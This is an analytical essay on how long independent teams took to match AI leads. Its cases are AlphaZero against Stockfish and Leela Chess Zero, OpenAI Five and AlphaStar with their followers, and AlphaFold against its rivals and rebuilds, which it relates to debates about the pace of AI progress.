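AlphaZero's lead of about 52 points was much smaller than AlphaGo's first lead over other Go programs, which was probably at least 900 points. It was also small compared with the usual rate of progress in computer chess. Stockfish's developers said that Stockfish 11, released in early 2020, was 150 points stronger than the version that lost to AlphaZero. That version dated from late 2016, so Stockfish gained roughly 50 points a year. AlphaZero did about as well against the January 2018 version, which suggests it was about one year ahead of the trend, compared with Christiano's estimate of ten years for AlphaGo Zero.

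The one-year figure may be too low. Stockfish's developers measure progress largely by playing new versions against old ones, which can exaggerate the gains. Silver and colleagues also pointed out that the many draws in high-level chess compress Elo differences.

Shogi, or Japanese chess, has few draws, so it gives some idea of how much this compression matters. AlphaZero won 91.2 percent of its games against the leading shogi program, Elmo, which corresponds to a lead of about 400 Elo points. But shogi programs had only recently begun to beat human champions, so they may have had more room for improvement. Chess therefore gives Christiano's argument some support, but the Elo figures probably overstate how much.

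### Leela Chess Zero

DeepMind never released AlphaZero's code or trained weights. In early 2018 Gary Linscott, who had worked on Stockfish, started an open-source chess program called Leela Chess Zero. According to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Leela Chess Zero*, he adapted Leela Zero, the volunteer-run Go program, and followed the method in DeepMind's papers.

Volunteers' computers played Leela's training games. Romstad had suggested in December 2017 that such a project might work, since AlphaZero needed far more computing than hobbyists could afford. An early appeal for help, *Help LCZero become the strongest chess engine on Earth*, rated the program at about international master level, one title below grandmaster.

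The developers also had to work out details that DeepMind had left out of its original paper. One of these "crucial details", as the Leela Chess Zero blog called them, was the value of a number that controls how readily the search tries new moves instead of those that have already done well. The team found one value too low and another, 5.0, too high. They could answer many of the remaining questions once DeepMind published pseudocode, an outline of the program, with its 2018 paper.

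In the TCEC season that began in November 2018, Leela rose through three divisions and lost the final to Stockfish 50½–49½. It beat Stockfish 53½–46½ in the next final on 28 May 2019, just under 18 months after DeepMind announced AlphaZero. The winning margin was small enough to be luck, but the combined score of the two finals, 103–97 to Leela according to *TCEC15*, shows that the programs were about equally strong.

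### Comparing Leela with AlphaZero

Leela and AlphaZero never played each other. By January 2019 Leela's users were arguing about which was stronger, and one of them doubted that DeepMind would ever allow a match (*Did 32585 outperform Alpha Zero at TCEC?*, 2019).

AlphaZero and Leela can be compared indirectly because both played Stockfish. By its developers' figures, Stockfish 10, from late 2018, was about 100 Elo points stronger than the version AlphaZero played. AlphaZero's results put it 52 points above that older version. In February 2019 Leela was roughly level with a slightly newer Stockfish than Stockfish 10, so it was about 100 points above the old version. On these figures, Leela had already passed AlphaZero. If Stockfish's real improvement was only half as large, Leela and AlphaZero were about equal.

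The estimate is rough because the matches used different hardware and openings. It is also uncertain because AlphaZero had similar results against the old Stockfish and the January 2018 version, which suggests that some of Stockfish's measured gains did not help it against AlphaZero. A reasonable estimate is that Leela, developed independently, took 14 to 18 months to equal the published AlphaZero. ChessBase reported in December 2018 that DeepMind already had a stronger version, according to Hassabis.

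By the same reasoning, Stockfish 10 may have passed the published AlphaZero within a year, even though it still used a hand-written scoring formula.

### A small network from shogi

Stockfish moved ahead for good with an idea from Yu Nasu, a Japanese shogi programmer. Nasu's *EUNN* (April 2018) described a neural network designed to run quickly on an ordinary processor.

Most strong shogi programs at the time scored a position by adding up weights, each for the relative positions of three pieces. After a move, the program only had to subtract the weights that no longer applied and add the new ones. A neural network can represent that a piece's position is useful in one situation and useless in another, which a simple sum cannot, but the networks in most other programs were so large that they needed graphics cards.

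Nasu's design, called NNUE, applies the same shortcut to the largest layer of a network. Its input is a list of 125,388 yes-or-no facts, each about where a player's king and one other piece stand. The first layer adds up the weights of the facts that are true and produces 256 numbers for each player. After a move, the program updates them:

new numbers = old numbers − weights of facts that stopped being true + weights of facts that became true

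If a player moves a piece other than the king without capturing anything, one fact stops being true for each player and another becomes true. Updating the layer takes 4 × 256 = 1,024 additions and subtractions, although it holds about 32 million weights. If a king moves, the program recalculates that player's 256 numbers from scratch.

The remaining layers turn the 512 numbers into 32, then into another 32, and finally into a single score. They need only 17,440 multiplications, and a processor can do many of these at once because the numbers are small integers. Nasu chose the layer sizes so that a program could examine about as many positions per second as with the old formula.

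### Stockfish adopts the network

Other programmers adapted NNUE to chess, and Stockfish's developers added it on 6 August 2020. Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* explains that they had trained the network on millions of positions, each scored by a search of moderate depth. The network therefore learned to estimate the score such a search would give without running the search.

In 60,000 fast games, Stockfish with a neural network was 93 Elo points stronger than the version with the hand-written formula. In another 40,000 games, with more time and eight threads, it was 89 points stronger. Both figures have a margin of error of about two points. Doggers reported in *Stockfish 12 Released, 130 Elo Points Stronger* that Stockfish 12, the first full release with the network, was about 130 points stronger than Stockfish 11. That put it 280 points above the version that lost to AlphaZero.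 Even if half of that gain came from measuring Stockfish against its own earlier versions, Stockfish 12 had comfortably passed AlphaZero's published strength.

Copeland's *Stockfish Absorbs NNUE, Claims 100 Elo Point Improvement* reports that the network roughly halved Stockfish's speed, but the program could still examine more than 50 million positions a second. Halving the speed reduces search depth only slightly. With ideal alpha-beta pruning, looking one ply further requires about six times as many positions, so a program at half speed loses about 0.4 plies. Modern programs skip many more moves, so they may lose about one ply. The network also let Stockfish evaluate every position it reached much more accurately.

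A tiny network with a deep search can beat a large network with a shallow one, partly because it looks further ahead. The large network evaluates quiet positions better, but it can miss a sacrifice that works only because of one precise move much later. A deep search can find that move by playing out the line, and the tiny network then only has to evaluate the final position reasonably well.

Alpha-beta pruning also depends on getting each score quickly. A small network on an ordinary processor can score a single position almost at once, whereas a graphics card works best when it scores many positions together. The approach would probably work less well in Go, where the number of legal moves makes deep search require much more computation.

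### Leela's training data

Stockfish later improved with Leela's help. The developers trained the network for Stockfish 14, released in 2021, on billions of positions scored by Leela and billions scored by Stockfish. Stockfish's release notes describe the freedom to combine the two sets of data as essential to the program's progress. Stockfish 14 won four times as many pairs of games against Stockfish 13 as it lost, though its network was also larger and better designed.

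Stockfish therefore benefited indirectly from DeepMind's published method, which had produced Leela. But Stockfish was already ahead before it used Leela's data, having won two more TCEC finals with its network by February 2021.

### The championships since 2019

Neither Stockfish nor Leela stayed ahead for long before Stockfish adopted the network. Stockfish won the TCEC final in October 2019. Leela took the title back in April 2020 and won Chess.com's 2020 championship 106–94. Stockfish then won the TCEC final in July 2020, still with its hand-written formula, and has won every TCEC season since. The table uses results from Chessdom's *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal*.

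| TCEC final ended | Opponent | Stockfish's score | How Stockfish scored positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2020 | Leela | 53½–46½ | Hand-written formula |
| October 2020 | Leela | 54½–45½ | Small network |
| August 2021 | Leela | 56–44 | Network trained partly on Leela's data |
| October 2023 | Leela | 52–48 | Small network only |
| September 2025 | Leela | 57½–42½ | Small network only |
| April 2026 | Reckless | 59–41 | Small network only |

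The scores depend on the opening positions the organisers choose, so they don't precisely measure how Stockfish's lead changed. But twelve titles in a row leave little doubt that Stockfish has been the strongest program in the contest. Its developers have continued to improve it. Stockfish 19, released in September 2026, is up to 44 Elo points stronger than Stockfish 18, which came out in January.

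Leela showed that outsiders could copy AlphaZero, but Stockfish, which came from the older tradition that AlphaZero had seemed to make obsolete, clearly surpassed both. Its developers kept a search method they had refined for years and used neural networks only to evaluate positions, where the networks were better. This is closer to Hanson's view of progress as a combination of many tools than to Yudkowsky's view. Yudkowsky was partly right about human knowledge, though. By August 2023 the hand-written evaluation formula was about 250 Elo points weaker than the network, and Stockfish's developers deleted it.

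## Dota 2 and StarCraft II: leads few tried to close, 2017 to 2026

AlphaZero's lead in chess lasted no more than about 18 months, because the developers of Leela and Stockfish kept working on their engines. In 2019 OpenAI reached professional level in Dota 2 and DeepMind did the same in StarCraft II, two video games that few other teams were trying to master. No other team has publicly matched OpenAI's Dota 2 program in more than seven years. A few teams, mostly in China, followed DeepMind in StarCraft II and needed far less computing power than it had used.

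### Why these games are harder than Go

In Dota 2, two teams of five players fight across a large map, each player controlling one hero. A team wins by destroying the main building in the other team's base. StarCraft II usually has two players. Each gathers resources, builds a base and an army, and tries to destroy the opponent's buildings. In both games, players see only the parts of the map near their own units, so they have to scout or guess what the enemy is doing.

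A game of Go lasts about 150 moves, with about 250 options at each. OpenAI's program made about 20,000 decisions in a 45-minute game of Dota 2, choosing each time among 8,000 to 80,000 actions. A StarCraft II program has about 10^26 possible actions at each step, because it can order any group of units to do many things in many places. The benefit of an early choice may appear only thousands of steps later. Dota 2 also requires teamwork, since one hero may have to give up gold or die so that the team can win.

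All this makes tree search impractical, so both programs let a neural network choose each action directly.

### How OpenAI Five learned

OpenAI showed a program that played Dota 2 one-against-one in 2017 and then built OpenAI Five for the team game. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes a network with 159 million weights and a memory of earlier events in the game. A separate copy of the network controlled each of the team's five heroes.

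The program learned by self-play rather than by imitating human games. It played 80 percent of its games against its latest version and 20 percent against older ones, so that it could still beat earlier strategies. Training made an action more probable if it led to a higher reward than the network had predicted. Wins alone gave too little guidance, so OpenAI also rewarded things that players agree are good, such as gaining gold or damaging a tower.

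To teach teamwork, OpenAI mixed each hero's own reward, ρ, with the team's average reward, ρ̄:

r = (1 − τ)ρ + τρ̄

Suppose one hero earns 10 points and the other four earn nothing, so the average is 2. If τ is 0, the hero keeps all 10 points. If τ is 0.5, the hero gets 6 and each teammate gets 1. If τ is 1, all five get 2. In OpenAI's tests, low values of τ worked best early in training, when each hero still had to learn the basics.

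OpenAI used a learning algorithm it had already published, and Berner and colleagues attribute the result mainly to scale. Training took 180 days over ten months and used up to 1,536 GPUs just to update the network. The game's publisher, Valve, kept changing the rules during that time. OpenAI adapted the trained network more than twenty times instead of starting again, the last time about a week before its biggest match.

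### From defeat to the world champions

| Date | Opponent | OpenAI Five's games won and lost |
|---|---|---|
| 5 August 2018 | A team of commentators | 2–1 |
| 9 August 2018 | Team Secret | 1–2 |
| 22–23 August 2018 | paiN Gaming and a team of Chinese veterans | 0–2 |
| October 2018 | Team Lithium | 3–0 |
| January 2019 | SG Esports | 4–0 |
| February 2019 | Alliance | 3–0 |
| 13 April 2019 | OG, the world champions | 2–0 |

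All five defeats lasted more than 35 minutes. At that stage the program relied on large early fights and could not recover if it fell behind. It later learned to avoid fights and gather resources when it was losing.

Two wins against OG are weak evidence, because a team of equal strength would win both games a quarter of the time. The 12 straight wins over four professional teams are much stronger evidence. A team of equal strength would win 12 in a row about once in 4,000 tries.

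OpenAI then let the public play for four days. OpenAI Five won 7,215 of 7,257 games, or 99.4 percent, but people had abandoned 3,140 of the games it won, some right after choosing heroes. Without those games, it still won 4,075 of 4,117, or 99 percent. Only 29 teams caused the 42 losses, so at least some teams won more than once and may have found a weakness they could exploit repeatedly.

These results show superhuman play, but only at a reduced version of Dota 2. OpenAI Five could play only 17 of the game's 117 heroes, and its opponents had to choose from the same 17. OpenAI also banned items that let a player control several units at once, and simple scripts handled some of the program's tasks, such as buying equipment. Professionals had practiced the full game for years, but presumably had practiced this version much less. The program also received all the visible information at once,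 while people had to click around the map to find it. In early tests, adding heroes slowed training only modestly, so OpenAI might have been able to remove the hero limit, the main restriction, with more computing power, but it never demonstrated this.

### AlphaStar's league

DeepMind's StarCraft II program, AlphaStar, began by imitating people. In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues report training it on 971,000 games by players in the top 22 percent. The game's publisher, Blizzard, had made these games public. Imitation alone produced a program better than 84 percent of ranked players.

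Self-play works less well in StarCraft II than in Go, because strategies can beat one another in a circle, like rock, paper and scissors. A program that only learns to beat its latest version may go round the circle without improving. DeepMind therefore trained a league of programs with different jobs:

- Main agents, which DeepMind meant to use against people, tried to beat every program in the league.
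- Main exploiters looked for any strategy that would beat the current main agents.
- League exploiters looked for strategies that would beat the whole league.

An exploiter did not have to be good in general. If it found a trick that worked, the main agents met that trick in training and learned to counter it. They chose most of their past opponents with a probability proportional to

(1 − w)^k

where w is the main agent's chance of winning and k is a positive constant. Suppose a main agent beats three opponents in 95, 70 and 40 percent of games, and k is 2. The weights are 0.0025, 0.09 and 0.36, so it plays the hardest opponent about 80 percent of the time and the easiest less than 1 percent.

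In smaller experiments, adding both kinds of exploiter raised the main agents' Elo rating from 1,540 to 1,824. Human games mattered even more, as an agent trained without them reached only 149, below the easiest opponent built into the game. DeepMind had improved AlphaGo by removing human knowledge to make AlphaGo Zero, but nobody there found a way to do the same for StarCraft II.

### The dispute over the January 2019 matches

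In January 2019 DeepMind announced that AlphaStar had beaten two professionals, known as TLO and MaNa, 5–0 each in private matches the month before. TLO played as the Protoss, one of the game's three races, but specialised in another, the Zerg. MaNa was a Protoss specialist.

Critics objected that AlphaStar had won through speed. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) reported that the system averaged about 280 actions a minute, compared with 390 for MaNa, and credited the wins to better decisions. But an average doesn't show when the actions happen. Korzekwa (2019), in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, found that MaNa's fastest bursts in one game came early and were mostly switches back and forth between the same two selections. AlphaStar's fastest bursts came in battle, with perfect accuracy. On six occasions it averaged more than 500 actions a minute for over five seconds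 of combat. Korzekwa found no clear case of a professional exceeding 400 to 450 in combat and concluded that the difference had substantially influenced the match.

AlphaStar also saw the whole map at once, except for what the game hides from both players, whereas people must move a camera. DeepMind trained another version that had to use a camera, and MaNa beat it in a live game on the day of the announcement. That version had trained for only seven days, half as long as the one that won 5–0, so the loss does not show how much the wider view had helped. The January results show that AlphaStar could beat a strong professional under conditions that favoured it.

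DeepMind tightened AlphaStar's limits that summer, requiring it to view the map through a camera and take at most 22 actions in any five seconds. TLO helped to set these limits. AlphaStar played anonymously on Blizzard's public server and reached Grandmaster, the top league, with all three races, ranking above 99.8 percent of about 90,000 ranked players in Europe.

AlphaStar was still not superhuman. Given its rank, more than a hundred players in Europe alone may have been better, and the final version played only 30 games with each race. Its opponents also did not know whom they were facing, so they could not prepare. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure how well it would do against people who played it repeatedly. The published games suggest that it would have struggled. *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II* points out that it rarely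 scouted and that Grandmasters easily beat it with unusual attacks, such as building gun towers beside its base early in the game. In DeepMind's October announcement, *AlphaStar* (2019), MaNa also said that a professional could still spot weaknesses.

### The StarCraft II followers

Chinese companies made the most serious attempts to follow AlphaStar. The start-up inspir.ai demonstrated its program, StarCraft Commander, at a conference in December 2019, less than two months after DeepMind published AlphaStar's full method. In *SCC*, Wang and Peng (2019) described it as playing at a "competitive human level". Within another year it beat top professionals at a live event. Tencent, which had built the Go program Fine Art, produced two more StarCraft programs.

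| Program | Date | Race it played | Training hardware | Results against people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaStar | October 2019 | All three | 3,072 TPU cores for 44 days | Above 99.8 percent of ranked players |
| StarCraft Commander | 2019–2020 | Terran | About a tenth of AlphaStar's computing | Beat top professionals at a live event |
| TStarBot-X | November 2020 | Zerg | 144 GPUs for 57 days | 11–1 against two Grandmasters |
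| ROA-Star | 2023 | Protoss | 64 GPUs for each program in the league | 35–30 against four professionals |

Tencent's smaller budget held back its first attempt. *TStarBot-X* (Han, Xiong et al., 2020) began with a faithful copy of AlphaStar's league, but Tencent could generate games at only 1/73 of DeepMind's speed. Within days, the copy settled on one of two simple early attacks and stopped exploring. It became competitive only after Tencent added new kinds of exploiter agents and wrote some basic rules of the game into the training. Even then, it played only one race on one map, without a camera limit. Tencent released the code and the trained weights.

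Huang and colleagues call their later program, ROA-Star, superhuman, which overstates the result. It won 54 percent of 65 games against professionals, a margin that luck could easily explain. But the test was harder than the one AlphaStar faced on the public server, because one of the professionals was the world's second-ranked Protoss player, and three of the four played 20 games each, which gave them time to look for weaknesses.

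If playing one race is enough to count as a match, other teams independently matched AlphaStar within one to two years of its January 2019 announcement. No published program has repeated its Grandmaster result with all three races, partly because of limited access to official rankings. DeepMind had Blizzard as a partner, but Han and colleagues could not get an official ranking for TStarBot-X because that required Blizzard's permission.

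Few teams followed. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) names three studies that improved on AlphaStar's league, all from inspir.ai or Tencent. OpenDILab, an open-source group linked to the Chinese company SenseTime, has released a program that plays Zerg and that it describes as Grandmaster level.

### Honor of Kings

No other lab appears to have published a serious attempt to rebuild OpenAI Five. The closest equivalent is Tencent's work on its own mobile game, Honor of Kings, which resembles Dota 2 but has shorter matches. In August 2019, less than four months after OG's defeat, Tencent's program beat a team of professionals. By 2020 it could play 40 heroes, and in a five-day public test it won 97.7 percent of about 642,000 games against highly ranked players.

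This was a different and probably easier game, so the result does not equal OpenAI Five's. But it shows that another company could train a program to play a five-player team game at a professional level, with more than twice as many heroes as OpenAI Five used.

### Unmatched and uncontested leads

A lead is *unmatched* if well-funded rivals have tried and failed to close it, and *uncontested* if none has tried. The two are easy to confuse because in both cases years pass without another team equaling the leader.

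Failed attempts to match a lead are the best evidence that it is unmatched, provided that the rivals had enough money. Tencent's failed copy of AlphaStar shows that the published method did not work on a small budget, but Tencent might have succeeded with DeepMind's hardware.

No such records exist for Dota 2, so the evidence has to come from how much computing power an attempt would have needed. After the OG match, OpenAI trained a new version from scratch in two months, using a fifth of the original computing power. It beat the old version in more than 98 percent of games, which corresponds to a lead of over 670 Elo points. OpenAI had the finished code and knew which settings worked, so a rival would have needed more computing power. But even the original run used only about a fifth of what OpenAI used to train its language model GPT-3 a year later. By the early 2020s, several companies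 were training language models at GPT-3's scale or above and could have afforded a Dota 2 program.

They had little reason to want one, since OpenAI had already won the publicity and language models promised far more revenue. OpenAI Five's lead therefore looks uncontested, while teams with much less computing power did contest AlphaStar's. These conclusions are tentative because companies rarely publish their failures, and some may have stayed out because they expected to fail.

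In November 2025 Elon Musk announced that he wanted xAI's next model, Grok 5, to play the best human team at League of Legends, another five-player game, in 2026. According to Sheep Esports' *Grok 5 wants to face the best LoL team* (2025), Grok would see the game only through a camera, and its reactions and clicking would be no faster than an average person's. The reigning champions, T1, accepted, and a co-founder of the game's publisher offered to discuss it (Sheep Esports, 2025). In November 2026 Musk was still speaking of Grok 5 as a future model, and there is no public report of a match. A win would go well beyond matching OpenAI Five, because Grok is a general model and Musk wants it to learn the game by reading and experimenting. A loss would be weak evidence about whether xAI could build a specialised program that wins.

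## Protein structure: AlphaFold and its rivals, 2018 to 2026

Academic groups had been trying to predict the shapes of proteins for decades before DeepMind took the lead, and 97 groups entered the contest that DeepMind won in 2020. By contrast, few teams tried to match OpenAI's Dota 2 program.

A protein is a chain of amino acids, often several hundred long, that folds into a particular three-dimensional shape. The shape largely determines what the protein does, so biologists and drug developers want to know it. Reading the order of the amino acids is cheap, but finding the shape by experiment takes months or years. In *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*, Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021) put the number of proteins with known structures at around 100,000 and known sequences in the billions. Structure prediction is an attempt to close this gap by calculating the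 shape from the sequence.

### A blind contest

The Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction, or CASP, has tested prediction methods every two years since 1994. The organisers look for proteins whose structures experimenters are about to solve, or have solved but not yet made public, and send out only the sequences. Teams typically have three weeks to return their predictions, and automatic servers have 72 hours (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2021, *Critical Assessment of Methods of Protein Structure Prediction (CASP)*). Independent assessors then compare the predictions with the experimental structures. A lead at CASP is hard to fake because entrants cannot train their programs on the answers.

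The main accuracy score, GDT_TS, runs from 0 to 100:

GDT_TS = (P₁ + P₂ + P₄ + P₈) / 4

P₁ is the percentage of amino acids within 1 ångström (Å) of their true position when the predicted and experimental structures are overlaid as closely as possible, P₂ is the percentage within 2 Å, and so on. An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, and a carbon atom is about 1.4 Å wide. If a prediction places 60 percent of the amino acids within 1 Å, 80 percent within 2 Å, 92 percent within 4 Å and all of them within 8 Å, it scores 83. A prediction that scores above 50 usually has the right overall fold. The practical maximum is about 90, because the experimental structures also contain errors.

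CASP ranks the teams by converting these scores to z-scores and adding up each team's z-scores over all targets. A z-score is the number of standard deviations by which a prediction beats the average entry for the same target.

### DeepMind's leads in 2018 and 2020

The first AlphaFold used an idea that academics had proposed in 1994. Two amino acids that touch in the folded protein tend to mutate together. If one becomes larger, for example, the other may have to become smaller for the protein to keep its shape. A program can therefore compare the same protein in many species and look for positions that change together. AlphaFold used a neural network to turn these patterns into estimated distances between amino acids, then adjusted a model of the protein until it fitted the distances.

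| | DeepMind | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| 2018, total z-score, all targets | 120.4 | 107.6 |
| 2018, total z-score, hardest targets | 52.8 | 36.6 |
| 2020, total z-score, all targets | 244.0 | 90.8 |
| 2020, median error along the protein's backbone | 0.96 Å | 2.8 Å |

DeepMind's total z-score in CASP's *TS Analysis* for 2018 was only 12 percent higher than that of the second group, Yang Zhang's laboratory at the University of Michigan. *Before and after AlphaFold2* reports a wider margin on the hardest targets, which resembled no known structure. But a program earns a high z-score by doing well where most others fail. DeepMind came third by average GDT_TS, with 70.5 points to Zhang's 71.7.

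The 2020 lead was much larger. In CASP's *TS Analysis* for that year, AlphaFold 2, a completely redesigned system, had 2.7 times the total of the second group, David Baker's at the University of Washington. Other groups beat AlphaFold 2 on only four of the 96 targets. About two-thirds of the best predictions scored above 90, which made them roughly as accurate as experiments. Jumper and colleagues also tested the system on more than 3,000 newer protein chains and found a median error of 1.46 Å, which suggests that the contest had not picked unusually easy proteins.

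How many years ahead of the trend AlphaFold's 2020 result was depends on which period one extrapolates from. On the hardest targets, the best scores rose from just over 60 in 2018 to about 85 in 2020. Earlier progress had been very uneven. Programs' accuracy at identifying which amino acids far apart in the chain touch stayed at around 20 percent from 2000 to 2014, then reached nearly 50 percent in 2016 and about 70 percent in 2018. A forecast based on the flat period would have put accurate structures decades away, while one based only on 2014 to 2018 might have put them much closer.

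By the summer of 2020, several academic groups had clearly passed the first AlphaFold's 2018 results, and public servers had roughly equalled them. DeepMind had published its method but not its code, so rivals did this independently. Catching up took at most about a year and a half, and may have taken less, since CASP takes place only every two years.

### How AlphaFold 2 worked

AlphaFold 2 turned a sequence into a structure in five steps:

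1. **Related sequences.** The program searches databases for similar proteins and lines them up in a table, with a row for each protein and a column for each position in the chain. Columns that change together may belong to amino acids that touch.
2. **Pairs.** A second table has an entry for every pair of amino acids in the protein. Each entry is a list of numbers that comes to describe how the two are related in space.
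3. **Exchange.** A network of 48 blocks, which DeepMind calls the Evoformer, updates both tables. In each block, patterns in the related sequences change the pair table, and the pair table changes which positions the network compares in the sequences.
4. **Structure.** The structure module treats each amino acid as a rigid piece with its own position and rotation. All the pieces start at the same point, facing the same way, and *AlphaFold2 and its applications in the fields of biology and medicine* counts eight blocks that then move and turn them.
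5. **Repetition.** The program feeds its results back into the network and runs it again, which makes the prediction noticeably more accurate.

The pair table has to describe a shape that can exist. For any three amino acids i, j and k, the distances must satisfy

d(i, j) ≤ d(i, k) + d(k, j)

If one amino acid is 5 Å from a second, and the second is 6 Å from a third, the first and third can be no more than 11 Å apart. A network that predicts each distance separately might put them 20 Å apart, and no structure could fit all three distances. The Evoformer therefore updates its representation of each pair using the other two pairs in each triangle. This makes consistent distances much easier to learn, though it does not guarantee them.

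AlphaFold 2's structure module lets neighbouring amino acids separate while it builds the structure, so it can correct one part of the protein without moving the rest. Later training makes the model more likely to connect them properly. A final physics-based adjustment removes the remaining faults but does not improve the accuracy score.

During training, the network reduced an error that can be written as

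error = average over all k and i of min(|xᵢ − yᵢ|, c)

Here xᵢ is where the network places atom i as seen from amino acid k, yᵢ is its true position as seen from the same amino acid, and c caps the effect of very large errors. Measuring from every amino acid helps the network get local details right. It also lets training distinguish a protein from its mirror image, which a list of distances could not do because the distances are the same in both.

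DeepMind trained the network on public experimental structures. It then used the network to predict structures for about 350,000 more sequences, kept the predictions with high confidence scores, and trained a new network on these and the experimental structures.

The program needed more repetition for some proteins than for others. It found the right shape for one contest protein early in the first pass, but for ORF8, a protein from the virus that causes Covid-19, it changed the shape several times and needed nearly the whole calculation.

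Much of AlphaFold 2 came from other people's work. Academic biologists had worked out how to use related sequences to predict structure, and decades of experiments supplied the training structures. Attention, which the Evoformer uses to learn which entries matter to one another, came from research on language. Computer vision researchers had already used repeated passes through a network. Kryshtafovych and colleagues judge that DeepMind's 2018 system drew directly on ideas from the CASP community, while the 2020 system also included important insights of DeepMind's own. One was to have the network output the structure itself instead of a set of distances for another program to fit.

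They also suspect that the other entrants together had far more people and computing power than DeepMind, but divided among many competing groups. This affects whether the field should count as crowded.

### RoseTTAFold and the release of AlphaFold 2

DeepMind presented AlphaFold 2 at the CASP conference in December 2020 but gave less detail than the organisers expected. Baker's group used what it learned there to build RoseTTAFold, which it published in July 2021, about seven and a half months after DeepMind's result. The program processes the sequence, the distances between amino acids and the three-dimensional positions in separate tracks, and passes information among them throughout the calculation.

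Baker's group developed RoseTTAFold independently, without DeepMind's code or weights, but it did not quite match DeepMind's accuracy. The group's paper, *Accurate prediction of protein structures and interactions using a 3-track neural network*, describes RoseTTAFold's accuracy as "approaching" that of DeepMind's system in the 2020 contest. Kryshtafovych and colleagues called the two similar. "Approaching" is probably the better description, since Baker's group had the most reason to claim a match. The group also tested RoseTTAFold after the contest had ended, which is weaker evidence than a blind entry.

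DeepMind published its full method the same month and released AlphaFold 2's trained weights and the code to run it. Anyone could then use the system, so rivals had much less reason to build an equal from scratch. The OpenFold project, led from Columbia University, retrained the system and reported in 2022 that its version matched the original's accuracy. This helped researchers who wanted to modify AlphaFold 2, because DeepMind had not released its training code. But OpenFold's developers worked from DeepMind's released code, so they did not match AlphaFold 2 independently.

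It is therefore unknown how long an independent team would have needed to match AlphaFold 2. Judging by RoseTTAFold, it might have taken a year or two, but it could have taken longer, because the last part of a gap can be the hardest to close.

### The contests of 2022 and 2024

DeepMind did not enter CASP in 2022, and no group stood out as DeepMind had in 2020. Most of the best entrants used AlphaFold 2 in some way. They made small improvements on single proteins by finding better sets of related sequences or by generating many predictions and choosing among them. AlphaFold also led to much greater progress on complexes, in which several proteins bind together.

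*Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology* (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2026) reports that most methods in CASP16, the 2024 protein structure prediction contest, included at least one version of AlphaFold, especially the successful ones. In most categories, the best group did slightly better than AlphaFold alone. According to *CASP16 Protein Monomer Structure Prediction Assessment*, the top three groups for single proteins all came from the Yang lab, which had adopted the newly released AlphaFold 3.

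None of these results matched AlphaFold independently, though the entrants added something of their own. The organisers gave every team about 8,000 ready-made AlphaFold 2 predictions for many targets. These helped some of the weaker groups but generally did not improve the best results, so good selection and good sequence data mattered more than the number of predictions.

Scores for single proteins had almost stopped rising by 2024, probably because the predictions were already about as close to the experimental structures as the experiments' own errors allow, not because the field had run out of ideas. Rivals' results were clustered near that limit, so the contest could no longer reveal a large lead on ordinary single proteins, even if one existed.

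A large lead was still possible in other categories. For small molecules bound to proteins, which matter most to drug developers, the organisers ran AlphaFold 3 as a comparison, and it comfortably beat every entrant. Its median error was just over 1 Å, though a minority of poor predictions raised the mean to nearly 2 Å. Entrants may have been at a disadvantage because AlphaFold 3's public server accepted only a limited list of small molecules. For RNA, a chemical relative of DNA, AlphaFold 3 did worse than the best group, which had combined AlphaFold 3 with an older physics-based method.

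### AlphaFold 3 and its rebuilds

In May 2024, DeepMind and its drug-discovery spin-off, Isomorphic Labs, published AlphaFold 3, which could predict how proteins bind to DNA, RNA and small molecules such as drugs. AlphaFold 2's structure module had treated each amino acid as a standard rigid piece, an approach that does not suit drug molecules, whose atoms can be arranged in almost any way. AlphaFold 3 instead predicts the position of every atom directly. It also relies less on related sequences, which it processes in a smaller part of the network.

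The part that positions the atoms uses *diffusion*, a technique that image generators had made popular. During training, the program takes a known structure and shifts its atoms at random:

shifted positions = true positions + σ × random numbers

The number σ sets the size of the shifts, and the network learns to recover the true positions from the shifted ones for both large and small σ. To predict a new structure, the program starts with atoms in random places and removes the randomness in many small steps.

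Suppose an atom is at position 14 along one axis and the network estimates that it belongs at 11. The program might move it to 13, make a new estimate after the other atoms have also moved, and continue. Early steps settle the overall arrangement, and later steps settle the details. Each random start can lead to a different structure, so users can generate hundreds of candidates and keep the one the program scores as most reliable.

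DeepMind at first withheld AlphaFold 3's code and offered only a free server with a daily limit. The paper described the method in enough detail for others to rebuild it, and several soon did. Baidu released HelixFold3 in August 2024, and the start-up Chai Discovery released Chai-1 in September. DeepMind released its code that November, with the weights available to academics on request. Researchers at MIT released Boltz-1 less than a week later, too soon for the code to have helped much. ByteDance had published its own rebuild, Protenix, by January 2025. OpenFold3 followed in October 2025 (Voss, 2026, *OpenFold 3 Pushes Protein AI From Prediction to Design*).

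Early rebuilds of AlphaFold 3 came close to its results on many tasks, according to their developers. If that is right, independent teams needed about four to six months to match most of what it could do. But developers choose their own tests, and outside checks have not always confirmed the results. Some rebuilds may also have trained partly on AlphaFold 2's public predictions to get more examples, which would make them less than fully independent even though they did not use AlphaFold 3 itself.

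### Antibodies took longer

The rebuilds did not catch up at predicting how an antibody fits its antigen, the particular target it binds to. Antibodies are proteins of the immune system, and many modern drugs are antibodies. Their fit is unusually hard to predict because the best evidence, the matching mutations that build up when two proteins work together for millions of years, is missing. The body can make a new antibody within weeks, which is too fast for such a record to form.

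In the 2024 CASP contest, the group that did best on immune complexes combined AlphaFold with a physics-based program that tries many ways of fitting two proteins together. The group still did poorly on three of the eight targets. CASP (2026) called these complexes a "major failure area" for deep learning and gave them their own category in the next contest.

AlphaFold 3 was far from reliable at this task, but it was well ahead of its rebuilds. Figures from Isomorphic Labs imply that it made highly accurate antibody predictions nearly nine times as often as Boltz-2, the 2025 successor to Boltz-1. The company has an interest in the comparison, since it helped develop AlphaFold 3 and sells its expertise to drug makers. The gap would probably also be smaller under a looser standard of accuracy.

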